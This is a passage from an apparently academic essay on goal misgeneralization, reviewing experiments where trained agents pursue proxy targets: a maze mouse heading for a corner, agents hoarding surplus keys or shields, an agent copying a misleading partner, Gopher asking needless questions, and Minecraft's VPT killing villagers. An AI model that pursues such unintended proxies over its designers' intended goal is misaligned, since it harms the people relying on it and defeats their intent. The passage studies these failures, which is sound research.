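The link between the channel and the mouse's move hardly changed outside the training region, but the move led toward the cheese less often. In the training region, a high total almost always meant that the cheese was up, while elsewhere it more often meant that the corner was up. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moving right. Outside the training region, the mouse went right in 98% of the selected mazes, but the cheese was to the right in only 33%.

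The two rows differ in more than the cheese's position, which the study acknowledges as a weakness of the comparison. When the cheese is in the training region, decision squares tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner.

A further experiment showed that channel 121 affects behaviour. The study placed cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, where going up would often be a mistake. With the channel set to zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. It reached cheese it had previously missed in 15.7% of the mazes, but missed cheese it had previously reached in 3.5%, so the channel was sometimes useful even there.

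These results locate part of the misgeneralization in the network but don't explain its origin. Something earlier in the network must produce the "up" signal, whether it points to the cheese or to the corner. The study's guess about the origin is that the network first learned to go to the corner, then to seek the cheese, and that training stopped once it succeeded every time, before the older tendency had disappeared.

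### One adjustable target or several pushes

If the network has one adjustable target, a navigation system is a good model for it. The edits to channel 55 fit this model well near the corner, because the mouse uses its existing navigation skill to reach a new spot. Mini and colleagues also point out that this skill could have depended on the cheese channels. If the network had used the cheese's position to locate the corner, contradictory values in different channels could have seriously damaged its navigation. In their experiments, the mouse still found its way through the maze.

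The last-layer results also suggest a shared skill, because the same channel helps the mouse go up whether the cheese or the corner lies that way. A network that had learned entirely separate sets of moves for each target would not need such a channel.

The editing results fit better with separate influences that add up, as *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* proposes, than with a single target. Setting channel 55 to zero made the mouse seek cheese slightly less, and editing all 11 channels gave more control than editing one. Replacing all of channel 55 with artificial values erased its record of the real cheese, but the mouse was only slightly less attracted to that cheese. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both edits at once.

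The best description may combine the two: the network adds up several pushes, some of which come from circuits with an adjustable target. This is stronger evidence of an end than the CoinRun agent's run to the right, because the mouse can reach a changed target by a suitable route. The evidence is still limited, since the target controls the mouse only in some parts of the maze, and a general habit of approaching cheese could use the same record of the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues also said they did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses these channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) makes a similar criticism, grouping their study with work that finds representations but does not analyse the algorithm the network has learned.

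### Editing the route instead of the target

The maze edits change the network's target without changing its ability to navigate. The opposite test, changing the route while keeping the target fixed, isn't possible in mazes without loops. Researchers have since studied networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and often has more than one way to do it.

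*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) edited one such network's internal plan. In some levels, the last box could reach its target by a short or a long route. The researchers took a pattern that normally marks squares the plan will not use and added it to squares on the short route. They also added a pattern for the first push along the long route. The network's plan changed, and the agent pushed the box the long way to the same target. This edit changed only the means of reaching the destination, unlike the cheese-maze edit, which changed the destination itself.

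In an earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), changing the network's record of which way a box would move had a strong effect on the agent, but changing its record of the next target had the intended effect in at most about 13% of cases. A network can therefore contain information about a target even though editing that information has little effect. The researchers edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, which may have weakened their edits because the rest of the network still held contradictory information.

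The same study found that if the experimenters imposed a worse plan and then stopped interfering, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. This is persistence in Lee and McShea's sense. It is stronger evidence of an end than a successful edit to the target alone, because the agent has to recover from outside interference. But it might have learned to do this by recovering from its own mistakes in training.

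A network can also fail because it plans poorly, even when its target stays the same. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a Sokoban network failed on a 40-by-40 level because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers adjusted the weights to let the plan extend further, the network solved the level. Poor planning may also partly explain the mouse's failures far from the corner, but it can't explain why the mouse so often turns towards the corner instead.

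Other work has looked for the same separation in different agents. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) trains a policy only to reach a goal in a small gridworld with two routes to it, then edits the policy's activations to make it prefer one route. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) moves the goal in a grid and transfers activations between the two versions of the task in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model. It first checks that the model chooses a best move in both versions and that no move is best in both, so that a lack of skill can't explain the result. It concludes that isolating the smallest edits that change the model's choice will need further work.

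*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an agent can head for the wrong place even when experimenters choose its goal and give it that goal as input. When the researchers started the agent closer to the goal, it first went to the nearest region that its network represented as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. In another experiment, they changed how the network represented one region, and the agent avoided that region and found other paths to the goal.

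## Keys, shields and a misleading partner: pursuing what no longer pays

In all the cheese-maze experiments, the cheese kept its value wherever it was placed. Four other experiments tested what a system does when the thing it pursued in training is no longer useful. These most closely resemble the outcome-devaluation tests on rats. By the criterion of those tests, a system that keeps pursuing the thing has a habit. But the game-playing agents among these systems also found their way to it through layouts they had never seen, as we would expect if it were one of their ends.

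### More keys than chests

Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted for their experiments, is a maze game in which an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Collected keys appear in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen, and opening a chest uses up one key. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

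With K keys and C chests, an agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. Suppose a training maze has four keys and eight chests, so each key lets the agent open one more chest. In a test maze with eight keys and four chests, the agent needs only four keys to open every chest, and the other four are useless.

The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though fetching the surplus keys only delayed its reward. Occasionally, it also spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory while chests stayed closed.

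Langosco and colleagues describe what the agent learned as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an attractive proxy because they provide more frequent feedback than chests. An agent early in training will often pick up a key without managing to take it to a chest.

Keys can't have been the agent's only end, though. An agent that cared only about keys would have had no reason to open chests, and would have earned nothing in training. If it cared about having keys, it would even have had reason to avoid chests, since opening one uses up a key. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, the training mazes already distinguished keys alone from the true goal, because an agent can maximise keys by leaving every chest shut. So training must also have given the agent some tendency to go to chests.

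The best evidence of a habit in this experiment is that the agent pursued the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. It already had those keys, so an agent whose end was to have keys would have had no reason to pursue the pictures. Keys were scarce in training, so the agent could usually spend them quickly and probably seldom saw many in the display. In the test, keys accumulated there, and the agent approached the pictures as it had learned to approach keys in the maze.

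The agent might instead have mistaken the pictures for keys it had yet to collect. A thirsty traveller who walks towards a mirage still wants water. The traveller would eventually give up, whereas the agent kept trying until time ran out. But the agent had no memory, so it could not learn from its failed attempts. Its persistence therefore doesn't rule out that it was pursuing an end and misperceived the pictures.

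### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes Monster Gridworld, which the DeepMind group designed to produce a similar failure. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that initially contains five apples, five shields and five monsters. It sees the whole grid and the number of shields it holds, which is at most ten. The agent gains 1 point for each apple. It loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns no points by itself.

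The group trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each training length, they trained ten networks, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes rarely had a reason to ignore shields. In the longer test, agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made the shields useless.

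The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents. Once the monsters had gone, both of these groups collected shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, so they were probably picking them up by accident.

The 25-step agents responded somewhat to the change. The DeepMind group places their behaviour in the middle of a spectrum, between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters are present. Because the published results are averages over eight networks, they don't show whether every network's preference for shields weakened or some networks switched to apples while others did not.

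The 25-step agents also had little chance to learn that shields could become useless, because monsters were almost always present in their experience. An agent that collected shields only for protection might sensibly stock up in case more monsters came. The 100-step agents had spent time in grids without monsters and had learned what earns reward there.

However, that experience makes the 100-step agents' success poor evidence of an end. Training had rewarded them for turning to apples when the monsters were gone, so two habits, one for grids with monsters and one for grids without, would produce the same switch. By contrast, a rat that passes the devaluation test stops pressing the lever even though it has never been rewarded for stopping.

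The follow-up post, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, describes an early problem that suggests a better test. In a first version of the game, agents avoided the monsters by running around the grid and did not collect shields. The researchers then made the monsters faster so that running worked less well. Experimenters could train an agent with the fast monsters, then test it with slow ones. If shields were only a means of avoiding monsters, the agent might start to run, since the researchers list dodging monsters among its skills. If it still sought out shields, they would seem to matter for some other reason.

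### When a means becomes an end

A miser may begin by saving money for what it can buy and end up wanting the money itself. Similarly, an agent that first collected keys to open chests might come to treat keys as ends in themselves. It would collect surplus keys even if it had learned that they open nothing. It would fail the devaluation test, as an agent acting from habit does, but unlike that agent, it would look for new ways to get keys.

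The devaluation test therefore needs a test of means beside it. For an agent that pursues keys, there are three possibilities:

| Why the agent pursues keys | Does it stop after learning that they are useless? | Does it find ways to get them that training never rewarded? |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | No | No |
| As a means to opening chests | Yes | Yes |
| As an end in themselves | No | Yes |

These predictions are for agents controlled purely by goals or purely by habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from goal-directed control, habit or both, so its source is hard to infer from behaviour alone. For instance, an agent might approach keys out of habit but plan its route to the nearest one.

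Neither Keys and Chests nor Monster Gridworld shows whether an agent would keep pursuing an object after learning that it is useless. In a devaluation experiment, the rat has learned that its food is now bad or, in the milder version that Carvalho and colleagues describe, has eaten its fill and knows from long experience what food is worth when it is full. The keys agent could see how many keys and chests there were, but it had trained only in mazes where keys were scarce. The 25-step agents could see that there were no monsters, but they had rarely been in that situation. Agents in both games could see the conditions that made the object useless under the rules, but training had given them little reason to connect those conditions with the object's value.

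The new routes also leave the question of means open, because they required only skills that training had already rewarded, as the CoinRun agent's jumps did. A stricter test would put a surplus key behind a barrier that the agent could open with a skill it had learned for another purpose. An agent with keys as an end should use that skill to get the key, while one with only a habit of walking towards keys should stay at the barrier.

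All three explanations therefore remain possible for both games. In Keys and Chests, the agent's pursuit of its inventory favours the habit explanation, but there is no comparable evidence about the shields.

### A partner that leads the agent astray

One of the four systems received information about its losses as they happened. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional landscape. The agent has a memory, and its observations include its latest reward. It must visit the spheres in a particular circular order, which changes from one episode to the next, and either direction counts as correct.

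The first sphere always earns 1 point. After that, a correct sphere earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. After a mistake, the agent continues as if the sphere it has just entered were its first. With *n* spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2 / (n − 1)!, or one in 12 for five spheres.

During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in a correct order, then disappeared at unpredictable moments. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the circuit and keep repeating it alone. Following earned no reward in itself. The agent also had to learn to predict the partner's position, because agents without this task treated the partner as background noise.

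Bhoopchand and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which the expert demonstrated one of the two correct directions. Every time the agent completed a correct circuit, it went in the direction the expert had shown.

The DeepMind group then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 trials with each kind of partner in landscapes with five spheres. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far worse than a random policy, which, like doing nothing, would usually have earned 0 or 1. Under the scoring rules, an agent that follows the anti-expert to ten spheres gains 1 point for the first and loses 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of −8.

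The agent would have done better by guessing than by following the anti-expert. After a mistake, two of the other four spheres are correct, because the agent may continue in either direction. A random choice among the four would therefore gain a point half the time, whereas following the anti-expert always led to a loss.

Shah and colleagues emphasise that the agent could observe its negative reward and still followed its misleading partner. By the devaluation criterion, this points to a habit more strongly than the behaviour with keys and shields does. But the agent's weights were fixed after training, so it could respond to its losses only through its memory and the rules it had already learned. As Bhoopchand and colleagues point out, it had met only near-perfect experts in training. When it lost a point there, it had probably strayed from the expert's route and needed to follow more closely.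 A penalty might therefore have encouraged the agent to keep copying, though no one has shown that it did.

An agent with this kind of network can learn to use feedback when training makes that worthwhile, just as the gridworld agents learned to ignore shields when their episodes were long enough. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained a similar agent in a small, flat landscape with four spheres. It first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the circuit, and finally to find a correct order for itself by experimenting. It eventually outperformed the expert. In the more complex landscapes, however, the training program kept adjusting the difficulty so that the agent continued to benefit from copying.

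Following its partner can't have been the misled agent's only end. In another test by Bhoopchand and colleagues, the partner demonstrated a wrong route for the first half of an episode and then disappeared, and the agent continued along that route alone.

Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to the procedure used with rats. The agent could first observe that the route lost points, and then had to choose what to do without the partner. Unlike a rat pressing a lever that delivers nothing, it also continued to receive penalties during the test, which gave it more opportunity to change its behavior. It kept following the route anyway, as would an agent with a general habit of copying a demonstration and then repeating it. In training, the agent had earned reward by repeating the circuit after the expert left.

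The agent might instead have pursued visiting the spheres in the demonstrated order as an end in itself. Bhoopchand and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it memorised a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the partner disappears, while keeping the order the same. An agent that had memorised a path would go to where the spheres used to be, while one that had memorised the order would take a new path to their new positions. Taking the new path would be better evidence of an end, much as a rat's unfamiliar turn towards the old food arm was. However, a habit of approaching each sphere in turn could also explain it.

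### Asking when nothing is unknown

Gopher's redundant questions about arithmetic look like the simplest case of continuing to do something useless. The questions are meant to find out unknown values, and an expression such as 6 + 2 has none. The prompt also began with instructions that the computer should give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher therefore had the relevant information in words, whereas the game-playing agents would have had to work it out from the screen.

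The DeepMind group tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. Its ten worked examples each asked two questions, but Gopher also handled one or three unknowns correctly, so it had not simply learned to ask two. With no unknowns, it asked for the value of a number already in the expression. For 9 − 8, it asked what 8 was, then gave the correct answer after the user replied with 8.

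According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the group came up with this experiment by reasoning that a system might learn that gathering information is "valuable for its own sake" if a task always required it. The first version they tried worked.

However, the published dialogues fit a habit better than a desire for information. If Gopher valued information for its own sake, we might expect it to ask about both numbers in 6 + 2, but it asked about one and then answered. In all ten examples, the computer's first reply was a question, and later replies were either a question or the answer, depending on what was still unknown. Gopher seems to have learned to open with a question whether or not it needed one, and then to ask only for what was missing.

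"Habit" describes Gopher less precisely than it does the other systems, because nobody rewarded Gopher for asking questions in this task. The ten examples were only part of its input and did not change its weights. Language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, and a question was the most consistent way to continue those examples.

### A key with no door

More recent language models can be much more sensitive to whether an object is useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B in a grid where it needed a key to open a locked door blocking the way to the goal. The model moved one square at a time, and the prompt explained what the key and the door did. The model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

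The researchers then removed the door but left the key, without retraining the model. The model now picked up the key in only 17% of runs and reached the goal in 98.9%. Some of those pickups may have been accidental, since reaching the key's square was enough to pick it up. We would expect so few pickups if the model had collected the key mainly to open the door.

The key still attracted the model somewhat, though. About 97% of the model's moves followed a shortest path to the goal, but 75% of the few remaining moves went towards the key. Some of these may have been chance, since even a random mistake will sometimes lead towards the key.

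In another test, the model could take either of two equally short paths to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly half we would expect if it had no preference between the paths. It reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs per grid, that difference could easily be due to chance.

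When both paths are equally short, taking the one with the key adds no distance, and a person might also take the key in case it proved useful. The 17% is better evidence that the key attracted the model for no good reason, since the prompt explained what keys were for and the grid had no door. The attraction may come from the model's training text, where a key in a game is usually worth having. If so, it would be a habit from training, but one too weak to control most of the model's choices.

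### Valuing water according to need

If an agent pursues something only as a means, it should value that thing more when it needs it. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, found this pattern in the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 points when its health rises or falls. Health has a maximum of 9 and declines if the agent runs out of food, water or energy.

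Naderi and colleagues took recorded moments from the game, changed selected details and compared the critic's estimates of future reward. For water, they used moments five steps before the agent drank, when water was in view. They set the agent's health to 2 or 9 and its internal water reserve to 0 or 9. They then either left the water in the scene or replaced it with grass. The value of having water in view is

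Δ(h, w) = V(h, w, water in view) − V(h, w, no water in view)

where V is the critic's estimate, *h* is the agent's health and *w* is its water reserve. If the critic takes need into account, Δ(2, 0), the value of water to a thirsty agent in poor health, should be positive and greater than Δ(2, 9), Δ(9, 0) and Δ(9, 9).

This was true in 82.25% of 9,473 moments. A similar test with cows, which the agent eats, succeeded in 83.24% of 9,692 moments. If the critic had ranked the four conditions at random, the neediest would have come first a quarter of the time.

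The effect of thirst was even more consistent than the overall figure shows. When the agent's health was low, the critic valued water more with an empty reserve than with a full one in 98.47% of moments. Most failures came from comparing thirsty agents in poor and good health, where the expected order held in 85.63% of moments.

The critic's estimate also depended on whether the agent could use what it saw. The agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 95.61% of 3,483 moments, the estimate was highest when the agent had the pickaxe and could see a diamond, compared with only one or neither. A critic that had only learned to associate diamonds with reward should have raised its estimate for any diamond in view.

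Naderi and colleagues trained this agent with the same model-free algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used for the keys agent, so such training can produce estimates that depend on need. But the Crafter agent had met water many times with both low and high reserves, whereas the keys agent had never trained in a maze with more keys than chests. The Crafter critic is more like the gridworld agents that trained for 100 steps, because training let it learn what the object was worth in each condition. Its estimates don't show that it could work out what water was worth if water became useless for some new reason.

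The result also concerns only one network's critic, and a critic's estimates can conflict with the actor's choices, as happened at CoinRun's end wall. A critic should also give a higher estimate when a thirsty agent is about to drink, regardless of why the agent drinks.

Some evidence suggests that the actor also responded to what still increased its total reward. In 69% of 10,000 recorded episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, which carried no penalty. Just before it did so, the critic predicted more losses than gains in 71.84% of cases. The agent's food, water or energy was almost always close to running out. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, that agent did not do this. But the original agent could have learned to walk into lava as a habit triggered by low reserves, since doing so avoided further losses in training.

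A direct test of the actor would use the same edits. Experimenters could fill the agent's water reserve shortly before it reached a lake and see whether it still stopped to drink. If it did, the need-dependent values in its critic would not be controlling its behaviour. If it walked past, it could be treating water as useful only when it is thirsty, but training could also have taught it two habits, drinking when its reserve is low and walking past when it is full. To distinguish these explanations, they would have to make water useless in a way the agent had never encountered while drinking, and let it learn about the change away from the lake.

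## The yellow gem and the red line: which object counts as the same end

The cheese-maze experiments changed only the cheese's location, so there was no question about which object was the target. An end can persist in a new environment only if something there counts as the same target, and sometimes several objects could qualify, each resembling the old target in a different way.

Langosco and colleagues created such a case with another version of their maze. They trained the mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at a random place in each maze, so no position could serve as a proxy. In the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there.

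Langosco and colleagues call this "observation ambiguity", because several visible features identified the goal in training. They say the result is goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the mouse to collect lines and not gems. The CoinRun result needed no such condition because the rewarded coin was still in the level, whereas here the rewarded object was gone and the training reward did not favour either replacement.

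### One colour channel

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked for the source of this preference by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them on over 10 million episodes.

A follow-up study first found a weakness in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. The original agent therefore often had no visible red line to choose.

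The researchers built simpler mazes, five squares wide, in which both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. The mazes had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. An agent heading for a yellow line still stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

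They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because green is no closer to yellow than red is.

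The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how the network receives colour. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, or colour channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. Against a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
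| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

The apparent preferences could then arise in these steps:

1. In training, the yellow line appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can earn the full reward by using either.
2. Suppose one agent happens to learn to find the line through the green channel.
3. When it meets a yellow gem and a red line, only the gem appears in that channel. The agent goes to the gem, as if it preferred colour to shape.
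4. When it meets a yellow gem and a green line, both appear. The green line looks exactly as the yellow line did in training, so the agent goes to the line, as if it preferred shape to colour.
5. An agent that uses the red channel does the opposite, choosing the red line over the gem but the gem over the green line.

The agent in step 3 uses no information about the red line, so it has not rejected the line. It is much like the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin without the coin affecting its moves.

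To test this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. If the account is right, agents that choose a green line over a red line should also choose the gem over the red line. They generally did, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second, less than the researchers had expected. Many agents had no strong preference between the two lines, which suggests they used both channels.

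The backgrounds seem to have influenced which color channel an agent learned to use. The original background textures contain uneven amounts of red, green and blue. With black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. So the backgrounds, as well as the objects, may have contributed to the original preference for the gem.

One result does not fit this account. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one channel. A yellow line looks the same in that channel, so the agents should have chosen it over a red gem. Instead, they split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why. The agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps treating them as walls, so the green in the yellow line might have led some of them to avoid it.

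### The same training, different targets

Agents trained in the same way can differ in what they treat as the target, even if they are equally good at the task. The trained agents took about four steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so these differences were not visible in their performance. The red-line test on textured backgrounds also revealed little of the variation, since most agents chose the gem. Only the green line showed how much the agents varied. Agents with different seeds may have learned different things even when they make the same choice in one test.

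Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Some differences between agents were rare. Only one agent both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but readily pursued purple lines.

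The researchers say such outliers occur in about one in 500 agents. This is roughly the rate of each particular oddity, so unusual agents as a whole are more common. The estimate is also imprecise, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

We therefore can't use a particular agent's training record, or tests on a few similar agents, to predict what it will treat as the same target. This also matters for Brown and Young's later finding that shape tended to outweigh colour in their maze agents, because they trained each agent with only one seed.

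### What the frog is snapping at

The yellow-line agents could be pursuing yellow things, lines, or whatever activates the green channel, since all three goals fit their training record. Which one an agent is pursuing is the same kind of question as whether a frog is snapping at flies or at small black dots.

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argues that natural selection can't answer the question about the frog. If evolution selected frogs for catching flies, then these frogs would not have done well had most of the dots been pellets. But evolution worked only on the frogs and dots that existed, so it could not distinguish catching flies from catching dots. Fodor draws a parallel with reinforcement, which can't distinguish them either if they always earn the same reward.

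Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it also affects what counts as a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dogs usually cause a certain mental state, but a fox in poor light sometimes causes it too. We would like to say the person has mistaken the fox for a dog, but if the state means "dog or fox", they have made no mistake. Similarly, the mouse at the gem may have mistaken it for a line, or it may have correctly found "a line or a gem".

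Fodor assumed that mental states have real contents, and concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope draw the opposite conclusion in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, as part of a wider case against goal realism. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, they deny that the frog has an inner goal with a perfectly definite content. They hold that representations are always fuzzy because they are human abstractions from regularities in behaviour. On this view, training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations the system is likely to meet, and doesn't have to install exactly the right inner target.

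A goal realist can reply that further tests narrow down the content of a goal. Evolution could not vary one feature at a time, but a scientist can, as Fodor himself points out. He also discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a machine that sorts pebbles through round holes. If all the round pebbles happen to be red, only red pebbles get through, but the machine still sorts by shape, as we can see from its holes. We can examine a trained network's mechanism too. Several descriptions may fit its training record equally well, even though the network responds to only some of the features in those descriptions.

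Realists disagree about what such an examination would establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) compares several theories that base content on biological function:

- Karen Neander holds that the frog represents something small, dark and moving, because its visual system responds to those features and not to nutritional value. By this reasoning, an agent that uses the green channel has a line-shaped patch of green as its target.
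- Ruth Millikan holds that the frog represents food, because food is what its prey-catching system needs in order to do its job. By this reasoning, the target might be the object that earned reward in training, and going to either the gem or the red line would be a mistake.
- Fred Dretske at one stage required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. The maze agents stop learning when training ends, so they would not have a definite target at all.

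No solution to the disjunction problem is commonly agreed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The maze tests showed that neither "anything yellow" nor "any line" describes what all the agents learned, and suggested that the colour channel explains much of their behaviour. But the tests did not identify a precise target for every agent. One agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem. It seems to have responded to both shape and colour, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know exactly how.

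More tests would narrow the target further, but a reductionist could say that they only add detail to a pattern of responses. But the realist doesn't need the target to be perfectly precise. Wanting tea explains why someone goes to the kitchen, even if they have never considered whether a herbal infusion would do. The frog argument is a good objection to perfectly definite inner goals, but it doesn't rule out real inner causes with imprecise targets.

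### A villager under the leaves

An agent that goes to the wrong object could have a different end, or could have the same end but have misperceived the object. Similarly, someone who goes out for sugar and comes home with salt may have changed their mind or picked up the wrong packet.

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) describes what looks like a mistaken perception in VPT, an agent with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft. In this game, players gather materials and make things from them. VPT learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and then from rewards for working towards a diamond pickaxe. It normally starts by running to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

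The researchers looked for villagers standing under tree leaves and found that VPT sometimes attacked them. The villagers quickly ran away, and VPT stopped attacking. The researchers then held a villager in brown clothes in place with invisible blocks, under leaves and logs. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT killed the villager, which took around 20 punches.

Jucys and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization, but also say VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk. They compare VPT to male jewel beetles that mistake brown beer bottles for females. If they are right about the mistake, VPT was still trying to get wood.

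Its other behaviour supports this. If attacking villagers had become its end, we would expect it to chase the ones that ran away. But in one recorded episode, it punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs, much as it does at a real tree.

In another trial, the researchers allowed VPT to attack only when its network gave attacking a probability of at least 99%. VPT left the villager alone and chopped a real tree. With a real tree directly in front of it, this probability is often above 99.99%, so the villager seems to have triggered attacking less strongly than a tree does. This trial was only preliminary, and VPT later got stuck trying to dig through grass. The researchers studied just one trained network, and they expect that networks trained with other seeds might treat the villager differently.

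This evidence doesn't show that getting wood is an end for VPT, because a habit of punching brown, upright shapes under leaves would also make it hit a villager under leaves and stop when the villager ran out into the open. The evidence does count against VPT having a new end of harming villagers, which the attack alone might suggest.

### Whether the gem was a mistake

We can call VPT's attack on the villager a mistake because its other behaviour shows what its punches are normally for. It chops trees to get logs and uses the logs to make tools, and a villager provides no logs. We have no such evidence for the maze agents. Reaching the line ended the episode in training, so nothing they did afterwards depended on whether they had reached a line or a gem, and their behaviour could not show that they had discovered an error.

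The agent's weights stayed the same between training and testing, so it may have kept the same end throughout. If it found the yellow line through the green channel, it was responding to a line-shaped patch of green all along, and in testing it went to the gem as the closest match because only the gem was visible in that channel. The designers' description of the agent's end, "reach the yellow line", was more specific than anything training had required.

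The gem case is better described as a partial match to a target that training never fully specified than as a clear change of end or a clear mistake. Whether the end "persisted" depends on how close a match we require and which features the particular agent uses.

Experimenters could detect a mistake by giving the object a further use. They could train an agent to carry a yellow line to a door that opens only for lines, then offer it a yellow gem and a red line. If it brought the gem, found that the door stayed shut and went back for the red line, we would have good reason to say it had picked up the wrong object. The agent would need a memory, which the original maze agents lacked. It would also need experience with doors that stayed shut. Otherwise, it might fail to go back only because it had never learned what to do next.

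## Agents trained on one object and then another: what survives retraining

The tests with the gem and the villager changed only what the agent saw. Brown and Young's study, published in May 2026, also changes the agent by training it to fetch a second object, and tests whether its attraction to the first persists.

The 12 training objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 agents on two objects in succession, all in mazes that contained only the rewarded object. They trained further agents in mazes that also contained a distractor object, bringing the total to 298 agents.

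The agent and the object start in random places, so no position can serve as a proxy. Each square has a one-in-five chance of being a wall, so these mazes, unlike the cheese mazes, can have more than one route to the same square.

In the tests, each maze held two objects, and the agent could reach either or neither. Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that no agent had met in training. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. Each agent's preferences were measured over 100 episodes with each pair, or 27,600 episodes in total.

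### One score for each object

Suppose an agent usually chooses a red cross over a blue ring, and a blue ring over a green circle. If it has a single ranking of objects, it should choose the red cross over the green circle even more reliably, but if its choice depends on the particular pair, it might choose either one.

To find out, Brown and Young used Elo scores, which chess players use to rate each other. Each object gets one score, V, for each agent, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

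P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If object A leads object B by 200 points, the agent should choose A over B with a probability of 0.76. If B also leads C by 200, A leads C by 400, and the agent should choose A over C with a probability of 0.91. Brown and Young also gave a score to reaching neither object, which they set to zero. The agent therefore tends to leave objects with negative scores alone, and most objects had negative scores on average.

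Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The predicted rates differed from the observed rates by about nine percentage points on average. So 24 scores summarise most of what an agent does in 276 situations, including many with objects it had never seen. Someone who attributed a stable set of preferences to the agent would predict its behaviour well.

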